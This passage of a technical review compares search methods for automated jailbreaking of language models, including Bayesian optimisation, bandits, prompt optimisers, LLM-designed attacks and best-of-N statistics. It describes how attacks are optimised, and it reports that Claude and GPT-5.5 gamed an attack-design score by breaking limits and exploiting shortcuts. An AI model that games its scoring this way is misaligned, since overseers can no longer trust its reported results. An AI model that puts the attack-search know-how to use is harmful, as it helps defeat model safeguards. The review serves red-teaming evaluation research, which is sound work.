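Basani and Zhang conclude that GASP surpasses earlier methods. It beat AdvPrompter, which also trains a language model to write prompts, on every target, with one attempt and with ten. But with one attempt each, at least one of the other five attacks beat GASP on four of the five targets. Basani and Zhang left out ten-attempt results for those five attacks because of the cost. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GASP and AdvPrompter performed about equally well on the two targets tested.

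The choice of judge changes the results more than the choice of attack. On Llama 3, GASP's success rate after ten attempts was 71% under GASPEval, 34% under StrongREJECT and 1% under the keyword rule. Basani and Zhang found that the keyword rule had wrongly classed harmful responses as refusals because they included warnings. That explains the 1%, but not the gap between the other two judges. GASPEval guided GASP's search, so GASP could have exploited GASPEval's mistakes, whereas the earlier attacks could not. The StrongREJECT figures are therefore the fairer comparison, and they still show GASP beating AdvPrompter after ten attempts on all five targets.

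GASP also reached success rates between 32% and 59% after ten attempts on seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests on three OpenAI models took 1,664 to 2,376 requests each and cost at most $4.41 per model. Basani and Zhang don't separate the requests used to train the generator from those used to attack the test goals, so the cost of attacking one more goal is unclear.

Basani and Zhang also compare GASP with AmpleGCG, an attack that reached an 84% success rate on Llama 3 after 74,000 queries. They report that GASP reached 68% on the same model after 2,500 queries, but 68% is their own result for Llama 3.1. Because the two attacks used such different numbers of queries, a fair comparison would plot each one's success rate against the number of queries, which Basani and Zhang recommend for future work.

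### Search or generator

GASP's success could come from the generator, the surrogate or the extra training. When Basani and Zhang tested the generator without the search and the training that depends on it, the generator performed poorly, particularly against Mistral and Falcon. This shows that feedback from the target matters, but not that a Gaussian process is needed to collect it, because picking six candidates at random would also provide some.

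Random picking could be hard to beat here. If the generator writes 22 candidates and five would work, six random picks include at least one of the five 83% of the time. If only one would work, six random picks include it 27% of the time, and a good surrogate would have more room to improve on random picking. But a Gaussian process fitted to only two to five results, each described by a long list of numbers, has little to base its predictions on.

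One of their other experiments comes close to a random control. With six tests per goal on Mistral, starting with two random candidates gave a higher success rate than starting with three or four. Each extra random start replaces a candidate that the surrogate would have chosen, so the result suggests that the surrogate's choices were better than random ones. But the experiment covers only one target, and the published figures are medians of three runs without error bars.

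Basani and Zhang also compared acquisition functions on Llama 3.1 and Llama 3. Expected improvement gave the highest success rate within a few rounds. A confidence-bound rule came close but took longer. Probability of improvement stalled early, which fits the theory that it favours small, safe gains. However, the rules had few chances to differ, with only about four choices per goal.

In a further test, the researchers changed how they produced the generator's first training examples, and the success rate stayed almost the same. They take this as a sign that the success comes mainly from the search, but it could equally come from the later training, which every version of the generator received.

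GASP sampled one response per candidate from targets running at a temperature of 0.9, which introduced noise that was absent from most of the tests of Bayesian red teaming. Suppose one candidate succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%. One pass-or-fail trial of each ranks them correctly 42% of the time, ranks them incorrectly 12% of the time, and produces a tie the other 46%. GASPEval's graded scores would break many of the ties, but a lucky response can still put the weaker candidate first. The search never retests a candidate, so it can't correct such a mistake, and the generator then trains on the faulty ranking.

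The Llama 3 results may show this problem. If each of ten attempts had a 6% chance of success, at least one would succeed on at most 46% of the goals, but GASP reached 71% as measured by GASPEval. The later prompts therefore seem to have worked better than the first, even though the ranking should have put the strongest prompt first. The evidence is weak because a 6% rate measured on 100 goals could really be 12%, which is high enough to allow the 71% result, and the StrongREJECT results don't show the same pattern. Testing the top two or three candidates several times each would settle the question with few extra queries.

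Noise also affects the test of the judge's 21 questions. Basani and Zhang removed one question at a time and reran GASP on ten goals. GASP succeeded on nine goals with all the questions, but on only two without the question about overall harmfulness, a drop too large to blame on chance. Most of the other removals left between five and eight successes, and with only ten goals, many of those drops could easily be due to chance.

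### From these experiments to prompt options

Bayesian red teaming could try 20,000 different messages because each needed only one reply. A scanner that spends 50 generations on each setting could test only 400 settings with the same number of queries. However, a few categorical options take far fewer numbers to encode than the text in Schneider and colleagues' tests, where long encodings hampered standard Bayesian optimisation, so a surrogate should learn about them faster. But the success of embeddings in a search over messages doesn't show that settings with shared options will have similar success rates.

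GASP also differs in its objective, which is to find a separate prompt for each goal, and it fits a new surrogate every time. A search over options looks for one setting that works across all the goals, so it can combine evidence from them.

Most of the targets were also weak by current standards. BlenderBot-3B and the other small chatbots predate ChatGPT, and they failed by giving offensive replies in ordinary conversation, not by complying with requests they should refuse. GASP's newest target was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since. GASP's success rate varied widely even among open models. A single attempt succeeded 64% to 86% of the time on Mistral and Falcon but only 6% to 11% of the time on the Llama models. A surrogate would have less to learn from on a target that refuses almost everything.

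Basani and Zhang also tested defences on Mistral and Falcon. The SafeDecoding defence cut the success rate of a single attempt to 9% and 12% on the two models. Allowing ten attempts raised the rates considerably, to as much as 86% with some of the other defences. This suggests that a defence can look strong against a single attempt and still fail against repeated attempts, though both models were easy to attack without a defence.

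No direct test on prompt options has turned up. Five searches of the arXiv preprint server in October 2026 found no study from that year that used Gaussian processes or Parzen estimators to search discrete options for red-teaming prompts. The searches did not cover the wider web, company reports or unpublished work. *REPRO* (2026), which introduces an evolutionary red-teaming method, treats it as an open question whether general prompt optimisers such as MIPROv2 can be adapted to attacks. Other recent work uses different kinds of search. For example, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses bandit algorithms, and *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses a coding agent.

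Two studies of evaluation support parts of the idea. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) concludes that relationships between prompts help predict where failures will occur. Baselines that used only neighbouring prompts were competitive, so a scanner might get much of the benefit from a method simpler than a Gaussian process. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small language models as surrogates to choose which test questions to label. Across four datasets, this reduced the error in estimated average performance by 32% compared with random choice. It did poorly in one case where many of the dataset's labels were wrong, and red-teaming could have the same problem because its labels come from a fallible judge. The study's task also differs from finding the setting with the highest success rate, which, unlike estimating an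 average, exposes the result to the winner's curse.

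## Experiments with bandits, prompt optimisers and language-model search

Other red-teaming studies search similar choices without a Gaussian process. Some use bandit algorithms to learn which known attack works best. Others give a language model the scores of earlier candidates and have it write new ones. Their results help show when a surrogate is worth using.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Shukla and colleagues applied bandits to 70 published jailbreaks, each of which transforms a request before it goes to the target model. They tested 15 open-weight targets, the largest with 120 billion parameters. For each of 9,036 training goals, the algorithm picks one transformation, and its only feedback is whether the judge marked the response as a success. It then applies what it has learnt to 1,239 new goals. One algorithm, EXP3, keeps a probability for each transformation and raises it after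 successes. Another, Thompson sampling, here needs only a separate estimate for each transformation.

On the new goals, Thompson sampling succeeded about 37 percentage points more often than picking a transformation at random each time, and EXP3 about 27 points more. Part of the benefit came from matching the transformation to the target model. One of the strongest transformations succeeded 73% of the time across the 15 models but only 6% on a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, where Thompson sampling reached 49%. A scanner that ordered its attacks by past success would have started with a poor choice on that model.

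Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because it ignores every result. A stronger baseline would spend the same 9,036 queries testing each of the 70 transformations on 129 goals, then keep the best. If a transformation's true success rate were 0.70, its measured rate would have a standard error of 0.04, so this method should usually choose a transformation within a few percentage points of the best. Shukla and colleagues argue against it with an example in which it chose a transformation that worked on only 5.1% of the new goals, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But they had deliberately ordered the training goals so that this method would choose badly. A transformation that works on 5% of 9,036 goals has about 450 successes, more than enough to fill the first 129 places. Shuffling the goals would prevent this, but they report no comparison on shuffled goals.

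Collecting far more data improved performance surprisingly little. Shukla and colleagues also ran an algorithm that uses the results of all 70 transformations for every goal, which takes 70 times as many queries as Thompson sampling. On subject areas left out of the training goals, it averaged 86.2%, against 84.6% for Thompson sampling.

In the same test, three bandits that also used an embedding of each goal's text averaged only 47% to 70%. Shukla and colleagues aren't sure why, but suspect an interaction between the embeddings and the models that made predictions from them. Adding a predictive model made the search worse here, even with thousands of results to learn from.

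The highest reported figure, 97%, is an ASR@5: five transformations were tried on each goal, and the goal counted as a success if any of them worked. The target models used greedy decoding, which removes the variation between generations. This did not reduce the variance of the bandit's pass-or-fail results at a given success rate, because each query used a new random goal.

### Sharing results across combinations

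A bandit that keeps a separate estimate for each combination has to try each one several times, which is impossible when there are more combinations than queries. WildTeaming, an earlier red-teaming method, draws on 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics collected from the internet, which make about 670 million pairs of one request and one tactic. It picks combinations at random and gives them to an attacking language model, which writes the prompt. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random choice with a small neural network.

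Each trial has four steps:

1. Draw 500 random combinations and describe each request and tactic by ten numbers, compressed from a sentence embedding.
2. Have the network, which has 2,201 weights, predict the judge's verdict on each combination.
3. Draw a random value from each prediction's distribution and choose the combination with the highest value.
4. Send the attacking model's prompt to the target, have the judge score the response, and update the network.

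The random value for combination x comes from a normal distribution:

$$\hat r(x)\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(h(x),\ \lambda\,\mathbf{g}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{U}^{-1}\mathbf{g}(x)\Big)$$

Here h(x) is the network's prediction and **g**(x) is its gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change with each weight. The matrix **U** accumulates the gradients of the combinations already tried, so the variance is small for similar combinations. The tester sets λ, and a larger value makes the search explore more. This method is Thompson sampling with a neural network as the surrogate, so it differs from the Bayesian optimisation described earlier mainly in the type of model. The program removes each combination once it succeeds, so repeating successful combinations can't inflate the success rate.

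Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per method against each of three targets. They used two versions of the network, one that favoured exploring and one that favoured exploiting what it had learnt. The last three columns show the number of different requests among the successes.

| Target | Random ASR | Exploring ASR | Exploiting ASR | Random, requests | Exploring, requests | Exploiting, requests |
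|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

Sampling error on 10,000 trials is about half a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. But the network chose the requests as well as the tactics. On Llama 3 70B, the exploiting version had five times as many successes as random combination, but they came from only 22% more requests. Its successful requests were also more alike, while its tactics stayed varied. Zymet and colleagues suggest that these targets guard against particular kinds of request more than particular kinds of tactic.

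Much of the gain may therefore come from finding requests that the target rarely refuses. That helps map where a target fails, but it wouldn't raise the average over a fixed set of goals, which is what a search over prompt options tries to maximise. The exploring version is better evidence of a broad search, because on every target it succeeded with 25% to 53% more requests than random combination did.

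The judge could also have inflated the exploiting version's lead. It read the attacking model's prompt together with the response, so the network may have learnt to choose combinations that produced offensive prompts. Bayesian red teaming had the same problem. Shukla and colleagues avoided it by showing their judge the original request instead of the transformed one.

In a further test, Zymet and colleagues fixed the goals to 400 from HarmBench and let the trained network choose only the tactics, with up to 150 attempts per goal. It succeeded on every goal with Mistral and on 93.4% with Llama 3 70B. The best rival, the adaptive method AutoDAN-Turbo, had reached 97.6% and 67.2% in earlier published tests. The test did not compare the network with random choice of tactics, which might have come close to the same result. If a random tactic works on a goal 3% of the time, at least one of 150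 attempts will succeed 99% of the time.

The choice of embedding had a large effect. Zymet and colleagues compared their usual embedding model, which is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, with BERT, an older model without that training. The network learnt faster and reached a higher success rate with the usual model. In a grid of prompt options, the kernel has to supply the information about which options are similar.

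### Starting from another target's results

A search can save queries by reusing what it learnt on another model. After training on Mistral, the exploiting version of Zymet and colleagues' network succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B without further training. That is nearly three times the random rate, but well below the 45.0% it reached after training on Llama 3 itself.

The exploring version did better after transfer (18.4%) than when it learnt on Llama 3 from scratch (15.5%). The comparison is biased towards the transferred network, because the 15.5% includes early trials in which the network trained from scratch had learnt almost nothing.

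Shukla and colleagues found that transfer worked well within a model family. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, EXP3 succeeded 89% of the time after learning on that model and 87% after learning on a 12-billion-parameter version. Probabilities learnt on Llama 3.1 8B worked only 21% of the time on Grok, a commercial model. In their tests, success on commercial models also varied with the time of day and the exact settings, so even results from the same target may go out of date quickly.

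A scanner could run most of its search on a small model, then test only the best candidates on a more expensive model from the same family.

### Programs scored on five goals

The methods above can only choose from what someone has already collected, whereas a language model can propose new candidates. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, represented attacks as short programs that chain text transformations, so each program resembles a setting whose options apply in order. In every round, the system gives a language model 15 existing programs as examples, and the model writes 20 new ones. The system tests each new program on five goals and adds those that beat the average to the pool of examples.

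Doumbouya and colleagues compared three ways to choose the examples. One chose at random, another favoured programs with high success rates, and the third favoured programs whose descendants had done well. Against GPT-4o, both other methods beat random choice. Favouring high success rates worked best, and its top 20 programs had an average success rate of more than 80% by the tenth round.

They tested on only five goals to speed up the search, and acknowledge that this made the estimates worse. Luck can then greatly inflate a top-20 average. Suppose the language model writes 200 programs in ten rounds, and every one has a true success rate of 0.40. On average, two will succeed on all five goals and 15 on four, so the top 20 will average about 79%. After 80 rounds and 1,600 such programs, the top 20 will average 96%, although the programs are no better than before. A rising top-20 curve is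 therefore weak evidence that the search is learning. The difference between the three methods is more reliable, since luck inflates all their curves.

Doumbouya and colleagues later tested the ten highest-scoring programs for each target on 50 goals. For Llama 3 8B, the top 20 programs had eventually averaged a success rate above 80% during the search, but no attack exceeded 74% in the later test. For GPT-4o, the best program still reached 94%.

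The largest drop was on Anthropic's models, where some programs had succeeded on all five goals. In the later test, the best rate on Claude 3 Sonnet was 44%. However, Anthropic had noticed the harmful content and added safety filters to the researchers' account, so both luck and a stronger defence contributed to the drop.

The rule for choosing examples also treated lucky scores as increasingly certain. For a program with measured success rate s, it draws a priority in round t from

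$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t(1-s)\big)$$

where λ is a constant that the tester sets. The mean of this distribution is s and its variance is s(1 − s)/(λt + 1), which shrinks as the rounds pass. But the system never retests the program, so a score of four out of five is no more trustworthy in round 50 than in round 5. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the variance shrinks only when new results arrive. The rule based on descendants does work this way, although it came second in the comparison, perhaps because a program's descendants are only indirect evidence of its own quality.

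The judge also made errors. Its labels matched the human consensus on 78% of 122 responses, compared with 93% for individual human annotators.

### Prompt optimisers built for ordinary tasks

*REPRO* left open whether general prompt optimisers could be adapted to attacks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) tried three optimisers from DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls. They left the harmful requests unchanged and optimised the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user message. The judge, GPT-5.1, scored each response from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (actively dangerous), and the optimisers searched for system prompts that raised the average score on 150 requests.

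| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple starting prompt | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

All three raised the score on every model. With SIMBA, the score on Qwen rose from 0.09 to 0.79, which shows how much a test with one fixed system prompt can understate the danger. These scores aren't success rates, so an average of 0.35 could mean that about a third of the responses were fully dangerous or that all of them were borderline.

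MIPROv2, the successor to MIPRO, is the optimiser with a Parzen estimator. Shamsi and colleagues don't mention the estimator, which may be why the searches described earlier found no red-teaming study that used one. SIMBA came first on all four models. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, but in their scores MIPROv2 is ahead of GEPA on Llama and Qwen and has a slightly higher average over the four models.

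The ranking doesn't show which search method is best, because the optimisers did different amounts of searching. MIPROv2 ran at its medium effort setting. GEPA ran at its light setting and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second model to review results. SIMBA took up to four steps with batches of 16 requests. Each optimiser ran with a single random seed, and none was compared with randomly chosen system prompts.

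The same judge guided the search and produced the final scores, so the optimisers could have benefited from its mistakes. The researchers checked 25 of its scores against their own judgement and agreed with them, but that is a small sample for a search that may favour unusual responses.

### Redesigning the method instead of tuning it

In the studies above, the search method stays the same while it looks for prompts. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, used language models to design the search method itself. They worked on white-box attacks, in which the attacker can use the model's internal calculations. Such an attack adds a short string of tokens to the prompt and adjusts them to make the target produce a chosen response. With the added string v and the chosen response t₁, …, t_T, the attack minimises

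$$L(v)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i\mid v,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The loss L is lower when the chosen response is more probable. The main comparison used random tokens as the response, so it involved no harmful requests and measured loss instead of attack success.

Panfilov and colleagues used Optuna to tune the parameters of 25 existing attack methods, with 100 trials for each. They also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of existing methods and had it write, test and revise new ones for 100 experiments. Three other language models did the same task. The table compares their best results on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

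| Method | Training loss | Loss on new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing method | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Designed by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Designed by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Designed by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Designed by GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Optuna had 25 times as many trials as Claude, so a shortage of trials doesn't explain its higher loss. But Optuna could only change the parameters of one method at a time, while Claude could also merge methods. Claude's best design combined parts of existing methods, and 46 of the versions Claude wrote changed only that design's parameters. Optuna automates this kind of tuning. The natural next test would be to run Optuna on Claude's design, but Panfilov and colleagues don't report doing so.

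Claude also depended on the library. When it started with only one basic method and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12, worse than Optuna's 1.70. GLM 5.1 did worse than Optuna even with the library. The advantage therefore came from a strong model with good material to recombine, and Panfilov and colleagues report seeing no fundamentally new algorithm.

Both kinds of search overfitted. Optuna's training loss kept falling after its loss on new responses had stopped improving. In a separate run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by lengthening the added string beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers had to tell it to stop. The results of a red-teaming search would need retesting on data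 outside the optimiser's control, more urgently if the optimiser is a language model.

None of this shows that a language model would beat Optuna at searching for high success rates. The loss is a continuous number that the program can calculate without sampling responses, so the program can detect small improvements immediately. Measured success rates are far noisier. A language model that reads only a few of them might come up with an explanation for a difference that was due to chance, then base its next ten proposals on that explanation.

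After the search, Panfilov and colleagues measured the finished methods' success rates on a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had hardened against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Claude's best method succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best method tuned by Optuna. So the method with the lower loss also produced more successful attacks, but only for attackers with access to the model's internals.

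Training loss alone can still be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers developed attacks using a single request to a model that screens for unsafe content, then tested them on 40 other requests. The strongest existing method had a training loss of 0.02 and succeeded on 48% of the other requests. One of Claude's methods had a higher training loss, 0.13, but succeeded on 80%.

### How much of the result comes from the search

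Comparing a guided search with an unguided version of it shows how much the guidance contributes. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 white-box and black-box attack methods on four open models, using 15 harmful requests, three random seeds and the same compute limit for each method. They ranked the methods by loss, with rank 1 being the best.

GCG, the usual standard for attacks that use gradients, had an average rank of about 4.5. PAL, a refinement of GCG, came first, averaging about 3. A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers averaged about 5. A gap of less than 1.5 in average rank could be chance, so this random method was about as good as GCG, though clearly worse than PAL. Comparing only PAL with GCG would not have shown how well random choice does when the rest of the method is good.

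These ranks correlated strongly (0.90) with the methods' ranking by actual jailbreak success. At a thirtieth of the full computation limit, the methods' ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with the final ranking, partly because some methods improve quickly and then stall. A surrogate could likewise look good after 200 generations but be no better than its rivals after 5,000.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested eight proposed improvements, one at a time, on Gemma 3 12B. They measured each by how well an attack developed on one request worked on 100 others. The most effective was a handcrafted prompt template from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Every attack that used it scored above 60%, but this success came mainly from the template rather than from the optimised text added to it, so the final rate alone would overstate the optimiser's contribution.

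The programs in Doumbouya and colleagues' study similarly depended on human design. When the language model could use only two general-purpose building blocks instead of specialised transformations, the top 20 programs averaged less than 70% after 80 rounds. For a garak probe, the choice of options could matter more than the search method. The simplest safeguard is to measure the starting setting as carefully as the final one and attribute only the difference to the search.

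### Equal budgets and the case for a surrogate

These comparisons gave the competing methods very different amounts of work.

| Comparison | Search effort | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues: bandits and random picking | One query per test goal, but only the bandits had 9,036 training queries | No |
| Zymet and colleagues: network and random combination | 10,000 trials each | Yes |
| Zymet and colleagues: network and published HarmBench results | Up to 150 attempts per goal, after different training | No |
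| Doumbouya and colleagues: three ways to choose examples | 20 programs per round, five goals each | Yes |
| Shamsi and colleagues: three DSPy optimisers | Different effort settings | No |
| Panfilov and colleagues: Claude and Optuna | 100 experiments and 2,500 trials | No |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif: 14 attack methods | Same limit on computation | Yes |

Only Zymet and colleagues' 10,000-trial test compares a surrogate with random choice on equal budgets and measures attack success. The surrogate did clearly better. The test used a space far too large for a simple bandit and embeddings that grouped similar choices. The surrogate's lead would probably shrink if the goals were fixed.

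A surrogate adds little on a small grid, and the poor results of Shukla and colleagues' embedding-based bandits show that it can make the search worse. Even with thousands of settings, a simple model that estimates an average effect for each option may capture most of the benefit, but none of these studies tested such a model.

Unlike a surrogate, which can only search the grid it is given, a language model can add an option that the probe's author never thought of. This would help most when every setting in the grid fails. A language model can also propose new levels for each option while a surrogate is used to choose which combinations get more generations. MIPROv2 already works in roughly this way. No published study has compared a surrogate with a language model using the same options, goals and number of queries to a black-box target, so it is unclear which would find the higher success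 rate.

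## Experiments that repeat the same prompt many times

Most of the searches above scored each prompt on one or a few responses, so they show little about how much success varies between attempts. Other researchers have measured this variation directly, using 50 to 10,000 attempts per prompt or goal. Their data show how noisy a search's measurements are and when the search should sample an old prompt again rather than try a new one.

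### How success rates are spread

Freenor used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to write 384 attacks, then sent each one to the target 50 times. The same model was also the target and the judge, and it ran at temperature 1 in all three roles. The measured success rates cluster near zero, with another group of attacks at higher rates.

Trying each attack only once can't show this spread. Suppose a tenth of the attacks work 80% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 8%, the same as if every attack worked 8% of the time, so one try per attack can't distinguish the two cases. With 50 tries each, about 10% of the attacks would succeed at least once in the first case and about 98% in the second.

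The full design in Freenor's appendix, with 384 repeats of each attack, would have taken 147,456 generations instead of 19,200. Repeating attacks, like repeating goals, does little to make the overall average more precise, but an optimiser needs a separate rate for each attack.

Freenor used the separate rates to improve the attack generator. The program looked for pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates, and showed them to a language model. The model wrote ten possible additions to the generator's instructions, and the program kept the one whose attacks had the highest average success rate. For comparison, Freenor ran the same procedure with pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. Both versions improved the generator, but the one with repeated trials improved it more. Freenor shows the gains only in charts.

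Noise in the single tries would explain the difference. Two attacks that both work 30% of the time give one success and one failure in 42% of single-try comparisons, so the language model would often have to explain a difference between equally effective attacks. With 50 tries each, their measured success rates would differ by at least 30 percentage points in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

However, the repeated trials took 19,200 generations and the single tries only 384. With the same number of generations, the single-try version could have tested 19,200 different attacks and drawn on far more pairs, though most would have been misleading. The experiment shows that better measurements help an optimiser, but not that repeating the same 384 attacks is the best use of 19,200 generations.

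### Predicting many attempts from a few

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success per goal. ASR@N measures how often at least one of N attempts succeeds, but measuring it directly for N = 1,000 takes at least 1,000 attempts on every goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from far fewer attempts.

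They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β across the goals. The number of successes k in n attempts on a goal then has a beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. The program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The chance that a goal survives all N attempts, averaged over the distribution, gives

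$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the share of surviving goals shrinks as a power of N.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average success rate is 9%. The table compares goals whose success rates follow this distribution with goals that all have the average rate.

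| Attempts per goal | ASR@N, goals vary | ASR@N, all goals at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | Almost 100% |

Attacks on easy goals succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to hard goals. A tester who knew only the average success rate would therefore greatly overestimate ASR@N.

In practice, Feng and colleagues get their best predictions by starting from the measured ASR@n and using only α from the fit:

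$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the example, ASR@100 is 0.736, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.398 = 0.895, close to the exact 0.894. A larger α means the success rate rises faster with more attempts. Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, which is inconsistent with their formula.

The researchers tested the method on 159 goals from HarmBench with three kinds of attack, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100 attempts per goal. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

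The baseline is easy to beat because it treats each goal's measured success rate as exact. It assumes that attacks on a goal with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, and that a goal with even one success is almost certain to have one within 1,000 attempts, so it predicts almost no growth beyond ASR@100. The beta-binomial error is small in absolute terms, but the largest single error was 6 points, and nine of the 12 predictions underestimated the risk, which is worse for a defender than overestimating it.

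The beta distribution passed statistical tests in nine of the 12 combinations. Some of the poor fits had too many goals with success rates near zero or one. The plain model also implies that, with enough attempts, every goal is eventually achieved. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some share of the goals is never achieved, but that share can't be estimated reliably from 100 attempts, because all 100 will fail 90% of the time on a goal with a true success rate of 0.1%.

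Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini used a trained model to write text to append to the request, and another made random changes to the letters of the prompt. The trained model had a higher success rate on the first attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the goals and the trained model on 75%. A search that compares settings by average success would rank the trained model higher.

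The fits also help show how much goals differ in red-teaming, which tests of correctness could not settle. Under a beta distribution, differences between goals account for a share 1/(α + β + 1) of the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. In the 12 fits, this share ranges from 6% to just over 60%. For a mean rate of 0.30 measured on ten goals with ten generations each, the standard error would range from 0.056 to 0.118, while the binomial formula gives 0.046. No single correction covers this range, so a tester has to estimate the spread for each attack and target.

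### A new variant or another generation

Each attempt in those experiments repeated the whole process. The attack produced a new prompt, the target answered it, and the judge marked the answer. A goal's success rate thus combines luck in the prompt with luck in the response. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two by drawing N random variants of a prompt and M generations from each. If p is the success rate of variant a on goal g, then

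$$\mathrm{ASR@}(N,M)=\mathbb{E}_g\Big[1-\big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_{g,a})^{M}\big]\big)^{N}\Big]$$

The inner average is the chance that one variant fails M times in a row.

For a fixed number of generations, using a new variant each time is on average at least as likely to produce a success as repeating one variant, provided the variants are drawn at random from the same distribution. This follows from probability alone, so it holds for any target. Suppose half the variants of a prompt never work and half work 20% of the time. Ten generations from one variant have a 45% chance of at least one success, because half the time the attacker has picked a variant that never works. One generation from each of ten variants has a 65% chance.

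Repeats become worthwhile when a new variant takes extra compute. The target has to process a new prompt before it can respond, but it can reuse that processing for further generations from the same prompt. Biroli calculated the best number of generations per variant for typical values fitted to Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model.

| Cost of processing a new variant, in generations | Best number of generations per variant |
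|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 9.1 |

A new prompt costs a scanner more when it contains many examples or when another language model has to translate or paraphrase it, which favours repeating prompts. An expensive judge makes repeats less worthwhile, because it has to assess every generation.

Biroli's attacker wants one success from any variant, whereas the purpose of a search over prompt options is to find which setting works best. If a setting leaves some freedom, for instance in the exact wording, the same reasoning favours using a new wording over repeating an old one when estimating the setting's average. A tester who wants the success rate of one exact prompt has to repeat that prompt.

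The differences between Biroli's variants are not all due to luck. In the fit for a typical prompt on Qwen 2.5 3B, the average success rate is about 5%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between variants. So most variants hardly ever work and a few work often, much like the spread in Freenor's attacks. A simple model given the target's internal state just before it responded could explain about two thirds of the differences between variants of a prompt. Something about a variant therefore makes it succeed, but a black-box surrogate would have to infer what that is from results alone.

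To explain the whole pattern, Biroli borrows a model from physics in which a response must cross a barrier to become unsafe:

$$p_{g,a}=e^{-u_g-h_{g,a}/T}$$

Here u is the goal's fixed resistance, h is a random barrier that differs between variants, and T is the temperature. The formula's value is capped at 1. Five numbers describe how u and the typical size of h vary across goals. With these, the model reproduced the measured success rates for up to 100 variants and 100 generations with an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for a fit that used 800 numbers. Because only h is divided by T, a lower temperature widens the differences between variants, so repeating a failed prompt becomes even less useful.

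### How far the predictions reach

Biroli disputes the power law in Feng and colleagues' formula. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share of surviving goals by the same factor. In Biroli's data on Qwen 2.5 7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, so the factor grew with the number of attempts. The barrier model and the beta model both predicted survival at up to 10,000 variants from results on up to 100. The barrier model was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta model by a factor of 1.6 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.9 on the 7-billion one.

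A rising exponent would also explain why most of Feng and colleagues' predictions were too low. Their method still suits a scanner better in one respect, because it can work with ten attempts per goal. Biroli fitted the barrier model to 30,000 generations per goal, 300 from each of 100 variants.
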